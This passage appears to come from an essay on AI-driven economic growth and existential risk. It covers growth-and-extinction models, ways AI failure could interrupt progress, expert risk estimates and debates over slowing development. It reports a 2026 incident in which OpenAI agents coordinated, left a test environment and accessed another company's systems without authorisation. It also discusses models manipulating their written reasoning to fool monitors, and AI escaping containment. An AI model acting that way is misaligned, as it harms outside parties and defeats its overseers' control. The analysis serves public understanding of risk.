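That result depends on treating a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Jones concedes that many people think extinction is worse, which would lower the acceptable risk. Growiec and Prettner add the evolutionary reason that a population can replace some of its members through births, but not all of them. Another problem is that the model compares AI now with no AI ever, and assumes that without AI the death rate would never fall. If ordinary medicine could bring the same gains a few decades later, the benefit of AI would only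 be getting them sooner.

The model also leaves out the option of pausing while researchers make AI safer. Houlden's extension of *The A.I. Dilemma* adds this option, and according to a correction from August 2025, pausing is the best choice in some cases.

Growiec and Prettner reach similar conclusions about γ in a wider range of scenarios, including some where extinction comes long after AI takes control. If well-being has a ceiling, their ideal planner would pay a great deal to reduce the risk, and might reject the AI if some risk remained. But they doubt such a planner will make the decision. A few political leaders and company heads may choose for everyone, under pressure from rivals and with unusually little fear of the risk.

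People could agree to spend much more on safety without agreeing on γ. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the value of roughly $10 million that Americans implicitly place on a life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. If the risk is spread over twenty years, this could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, as long as the spending works. In most of the cases Jones tries, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified even if future generations are given no weight. For the United States, 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Stanford GSB (2026).

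### Whether faster growth could make extinction less likely

In his models, Jones assumes that a society that rejects AI faces no extinction risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that some existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, is dangerous. If technology stopped advancing, that risk would continue forever, and extinction would eventually be certain. Resetting the world to 1924 would not help much either. People might be safer at first, but they would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

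Their first argument is that faster progress shortens the dangerous period. Suppose the world must pass through a stage of technology that carries an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, after which it is safe. If this takes a century at 2% growth, the total risk is about 10%. At 30% growth, it would take seven and a half years, and the total risk would be less than 1%. If no safe stage ever comes, extinction is certain at any speed, so faster progress does no harm.

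The second argument is that richer societies pay more for safety. In the model, people can give up part of the consumption that technology makes possible, either by spending on safety or by banning dangerous products. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's example, doubling the level of technology doubles the annual risk, while halving the share of possible consumption that people keep cuts the risk to a quarter. If people put the whole gain from a doubling into safety, they consume as much as before and the risk halves.

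When people are poor, they prefer to consume the gains. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they give up a growing share of consumption for safety. The annual risk therefore rises at first and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution. If γ is above 1, the risk falls fast enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. If γ is 1 or below, people consume too much of the gains, and extinction is eventually certain.

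Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate this with γ at 1.5, growth of 2% and a present risk of 0.1% a year. The risk starts to fall in about 2050, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points. Their formulas also imply that, within a century of starting to sacrifice consumption for safety, people would be giving up more than two thirds of what they could consume.

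These results depend on the danger coming from having a technology rather than from introducing it. If each new invention is a risk, inventing faster does not reduce the number of risks. Doubling the pace might double the annual risk and halve the time, leaving the total risk unchanged. If it quadrupled the annual risk, because people had less time to notice mistakes, the total would double. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that faster growth could then be more dangerous, although good policy would make this less likely.

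The argument also requires safety measures to speed up along with everything else. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which protection improves at a fixed pace, however fast technology advances. Speeding up technology then turns a good chance of survival into certain extinction. AI might create this imbalance if it designed new pathogens in days while vaccines still needed months of trials.

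A summary of Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* criticises an earlier version of the model for assuming that consumption causes the danger, when technology more plausibly does. The 2024 version allows technology to raise the risk directly, which largely answers this objection. The assumption that governments will respond sensibly is harder to defend. A commenter on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a discussion of an early draft, objected that countries, however rich, may build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Each might want to spend more on safety but be afraid to slow down alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could reverse their result.

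The latest version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, from December 2025, concludes that the safest rate of technological growth is usually above zero and "may easily be high". This is a good argument against permanent stagnation but much weaker support for explosive growth, which would leave governments far less time to respond to each advance.

Whether to delay AI depends on how dangerous the world is without it. Suppose AI brings a one-time extinction risk of 5% but afterwards removes a background risk of 0.1% a year. Over any period longer than about 51 years, adopting it makes survival more likely than never adopting it. But if waiting 20 years would halve the risk from AI, the delay would cut that risk by 2.5 percentage points while adding about 2 points of background risk. Waiting would then be slightly safer, or much safer if the background risk were only 0.01% a year.

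## How failures of advanced AI could interrupt the acceleration

AI could fail in ways that stop growth for a few years, slow it for decades or end it permanently. Growth could also continue while people lose control of it. Models of growth and extinction usually reduce these possibilities to a single AI catastrophe that either happens or doesn't.

### Four possible outcomes

| Outcome | What happens to growth | What would have to be true |
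|---|---|---|
| Setback | It falls, then resumes | People can repair the damage, stop the systems that caused it, and are willing to use advanced AI again |
| Chosen slowdown | AI advances slowly for decades | An accident leads governments to adopt strict rules, nearly every country able to build advanced AI keeps to them, and the rules outlast the fear |
| Collapse | It stops for good | Most people die or lose the means to rebuild, nobody intervenes in time, and machines can't run the economy without people |
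| Loss of control | It continues and may speed up | AI systems, or a few people who command them, run production and defence, and everyone else has lost any realistic way to take power back |

Losing control of AI would be a catastrophe for people, but it need not interrupt growth. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, define permanent disempowerment as humanity permanently losing any meaningful influence over where civilisation goes, and note that this could happen despite material prosperity. Gross world product might grow 30% a year throughout. So someone who sees a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe shouldn't just subtract 20 percentage points from the chance of explosive growth, because some of those catastrophes would happen during such growth and partly because of it.

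Human extinction would end technological progress today, because people run the power stations, mines and chip factories. If robots did that work, AI systems might go on building and expanding a machine economy after everyone had died. Whether an AI failure that killed everyone also caused a technological collapse could therefore depend on how early it came.

Collapse is harder to cause than severe damage, because people live in many places and in very different circumstances, and some would probably adapt. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail, and that evidence for one of these failures is not evidence for the others.

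Loss of control could happen without any disaster. Governments and companies might hand one decision after another to AI because it decided better or at lower cost, until people no longer understood the systems well enough to take the decisions back. Delegation isn't a catastrophe as long as people can still overrule or replace the systems.

### Why very fast progress is dangerous

In their paper on automated AI research, Chan and colleagues name three dangers of an intelligence explosion. AI could advance faster than society can respond, people could lose oversight of AI research, and checks on power could break down.

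Threats can speed up more than defences because defending often takes more physical work. In Chan and colleagues' example, AI could help design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to people one at a time. Suppose designing either takes a year, and vaccinating everyone takes another. If AI cuts the design time to a month, a vaccination campaign finishes after 13 months instead of 24. But in the year spent vaccinating people against one virus, attackers could design twelve new viruses instead of one.

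The example makes the attackers' task look too easy, since they would still have to produce the virus in a laboratory. Governments can also stock defences that work against many diseases, such as protective masks, before they know what the threat is. In computer security, attack and defence are both mostly digital, so defences might keep pace with attacks, although organisations can be slow to install them. The order of advances also matters, because AI might become very capable in biology before developers have good safeguards against misuse.

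Oversight gets harder as machines do more of the research. If a laboratory's work sped up tenfold with the same number of staff, they would have a tenth as much time to check each result. They could also lose the expertise needed to notice problems. AI systems could check one another, but nobody yet knows how to make that reliable. A system with the wrong aims might then pass them on to the successors it helped build, or escape from the computers meant to contain it.

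One of the main ways to check on a model is to read the reasoning it writes as it works. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that this method is becoming less reliable. Advanced models can manipulate their written reasoning, and can do some complex tasks without writing any.

AI systems would need more than intelligence to take control by themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki list five other conditions: freedom to act, access to important systems, the ability to keep running when people try to stop them, strategic skill, and weak safeguards. People could therefore prevent a takeover at several points, but competition between companies could weaken many of the safeguards at once.

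Checks on power work only while nobody can vastly outthink and outperform everyone else. An intelligence explosion could turn a country's small lead in military research into a decisive one, and rivals that saw this coming might attack while they still could. It would be enough for a government to believe, even wrongly, that its rival was months away from an unbeatable lead and that destroying data centres would prevent it. The resulting war could set back technological progress, or cause a collapse if it became nuclear. If nobody attacked, the leading country's AI might give a few officials or executives power over everyone else while technology kept advancing.

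Chan and colleagues also give reasons for hope. AI might become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it does at everything else, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation could slow the arrival of dangerous technologies. AI could speed up safety research and help governments respond faster. Rivals might soon copy the leader's advances, which would help preserve the balance of power, and advances that favour defenders could make conflict less likely.

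Some of these reassurances conflict with one another. If advanced AI spreads quickly, no country gets a decisive lead, but more people can misuse it. Slow experiments and supply chains would also delay many defences and much of the expected growth. And rivals may not be able to copy advances fast enough to keep up. A four-month lag is small at today's pace, but if progress were ten times as fast, it would equal more than three years of progress at today's rate.

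### OpenAI's pause in 2026

An AI failure has already briefly interrupted AI research. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents, assigned to work separately on a security test, coordinated, left the test environment and gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks while it tightened security and extended monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning runs were still on hold in mid-August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

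Some of the costs will outlast the pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed for the monitored work. This is expensive but barely slows progress, because OpenAI's spending on computing has been growing fast enough to rise 20% in about seven weeks.

A later restriction shows how easily computing moves to other work. On 7 August, OpenAI limited where its staff could run the unreleased GPT-6 Astra because the model appeared dangerously good at hacking. Over the following week, the computing used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing for other models rose by 17%, which offset about 85% of the fall. OpenAI's percentages imply that Astra-class models had used about a quarter of the total, so the total fell by only about 2%.

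The restriction may still have made the work safer, since the other models were presumably less dangerous. But a rule that covers one kind of AI research could mostly redirect effort to other kinds. To slow AI progress as a whole, a government would have to limit total computing, or make sure companies used the computing freed up by the rule for work that did not speed up AI.

OpenAI's pause was the mildest kind of setback. The company could stop the systems involved, the damage was limited, and it had strong reasons to start again. It began releasing Astra in early September.

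### How nuclear power slowed

Nuclear power is an example of a technology whose growth slowed for decades after accidents. According to Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power*, about 20 new reactors a year came into operation in the 15 years before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, but five years after it, the average was four a year. Nuclear power's share of the world's electricity fell from a peak of 17.5% in 1996 to 9% in 2023, according to a paper published by BMK, Austria's climate ministry.

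The slowdown was mostly in democracies, which had 294 of the world's 363 reactors in 1985. *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024) found that fossil fuel companies gave more money to American politicians after Chernobyl, and that these donations became linked to votes against nuclear power. British members of parliament sponsored by miners' unions also spoke against it much more often. A serious AI accident could similarly help industries and unions that already wanted to restrict AI but lacked public support.

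Accidents can also slow a technology by making it more expensive. According to *Four Ways to Scale Up* (2021), safety standards that rose after each major accident are one reason private companies struggle to make money from nuclear reactors.

But accidents explain only part of the decline. Construction starts peaked at 44 reactors in 1976, three years before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island and ten years before Chernobyl. Reactors take years to build, so much of the drop just after 1986 must have come from decisions made before Chernobyl. Electricity demand was also growing more slowly than planners had expected, and reactors were expensive. Makarin and colleagues estimate that Chernobyl left the world with 389 fewer nuclear plants, a figure quoted in Reason's *Nuclear Energy Prevents Air Pollution and Saves Lives*. The estimate assumes that construction would otherwise have continued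 on its earlier trend, so it is probably too high.

The slowdown in building reactors also shortened lives, because countries burned more fossil fuel instead. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the resulting air pollution has caused the loss of 318 million years of life since 1986, though they warn against taking this number literally. They could not calculate how much harm the world avoided by having fewer reactors that might melt down. Some of that safety gain was lost because operators kept old reactors running past their planned retirement, and these had more accidents.

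Not every country slowed its nuclear construction. The IEA's *The Path to a New Era for Nuclear Energy* (2025) counts 63 reactors under construction at the end of 2024, half of them in China. By April 2026 there were about 70, according to the news agency UNB.

Advanced AI would probably be harder to hold back than nuclear power. A country that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas and keep its economy growing, but a country that gave up advanced AI might have no substitute and would fear falling behind its rivals. AI is also getting cheaper, while reactors were getting more expensive. But advanced AI depends on a few chip makers and on enormous data centres that governments can find. An accident alone might delay AI by months or a few years. A slowdown lasting decades would probably also require an international agreement, or for AI to have disappointed its investors.

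### Expert estimates of the risk

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe range from near 0 to near 100%. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who considers it effectively zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio's 2023 estimate of 20% and Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25%. Bengio and Amodei were estimating the chance of a catastrophe, which need not mean extinction.

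Typical AI researchers give lower figures. In the 2023 survey described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 1,321 of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives their median answer as 5% and the average as 16.2%. The more worried half must therefore have averaged at least 27%. The survey included four versions of the question, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for three of them and 10% for the other. The median rose to 10% in the December 2024 survey.

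Estimates vary widely depending on who is asked. The audience at a public event on AI risk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5% before the event began, but these people had chosen to attend. Growiec and Prettner report that in March 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 5% chance that nearly everyone would die by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. In 2020, Toby Ord put the risk from all causes at about one in six, including about 10 percentage points from AI.

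Some sceptics object to asking the question at all. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part in the 2023 survey because of how it framed the subject, and critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* think speculation about extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey of over 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their greatest worry about AI. This result is compatible with the 2023 survey, because someone can see a 5% chance of extinction and still worry more about a harm that is almost certain.

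Differences in knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. Many experts in the 2025 survey knew little about the main ideas in AI safety. Knowing little could lead people to underestimate the risk, but people who already think the risk is high are more likely to study it.

None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that AI will interrupt growth. The researchers' question combined extinction with loss of power, and technology could keep advancing after people lost control. It also left out setbacks and deliberate slowdowns, which would interrupt growth without being existential catastrophes.

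### Whether to slow down deliberately

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the American government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. The signatories included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The basic argument for slowing is that safety research takes time, and that people can end a delay but may not be able to undo a catastrophe. Pachocki wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment (making AI behave as people intend) and monitoring well enough to continue at full speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards.

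Each company has a reason not to slow down first, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes. Suppose two companies would both rather slow down together than race. Each can win by racing if the other slows down, and loses by slowing down if the other races, so without an agreement both race. In a September statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the companies to agree on a common pace.

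American companies could not solve the problem alone, because developers in other countries might carry on. The proposed international agreement on superintelligence would therefore include every relevant company and government. Over 50,000 people had signed a letter supporting a ban by the time of CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supported building it. Either plan would need reliable ways to check for cheating, and Chan and colleagues want governments to start developing these now.

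One argument against delaying superintelligence is that about 170,000 people die every day. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, argues that superintelligence could save many of them by curing diseases and ageing. In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. With it, their yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, so they live another 1,400 years on average. Launching it immediately raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to about 40 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the chance would have to be below 33%.

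Those figures compare launching now with never launching. When waiting makes AI safer, the best delay in Bostrom's model is usually between zero and nine years. Suppose the risk of disaster starts at 20% and falls by a fifth each year. The model then favors waiting about three years, until the risk is just under 10%. After that, the extra safety from another year's wait would not justify the deaths during that year.

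This simple version exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It uses the same constant death rate for everyone, 2.5% a year, which leaves people an average of 40 years to live. But only about 0.8% of the world's population dies each year, or 170,000 people a day, because most people are not yet old. At that rate, the best delay in the example is more than eight years.

Bostrom also considers only people already alive. If future generations count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and a longer delay is easier to justify. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, objects even from the standpoint of someone alive today. He is 58 and thinks the race to superintelligence threatens his chance of reaching 65. He finds the case for accelerating it "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

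Delay might also make the world less safe. Pachocki's strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI. If only careful developers slow down, careless ones may take the lead. Chan and colleagues add that a government could abuse badly designed rules to hold back every company except one it favours.

Bostrom often prefers to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause briefly before fully deploying it. During the pause, researchers could test the actual system instead of guessing what it would be like. But the pressure to continue would be strongest then, because the leading company would be closest to an enormous reward and might not know how far behind its rivals were.

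The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, suggests agreeing in advance which kinds of automated AI research are too dangerous to continue without better safeguards. A company that reached one of these kinds of research would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research, or to helping more people use existing AI. IFP argues that preparation would also make panicked rules, such as a ban on new data centres, less likely after an accident.

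Under this plan, AI could still improve much faster than it does now. If an agreement spread a century of technological progress over twenty years instead of ten, technology would advance five times as fast as usual.
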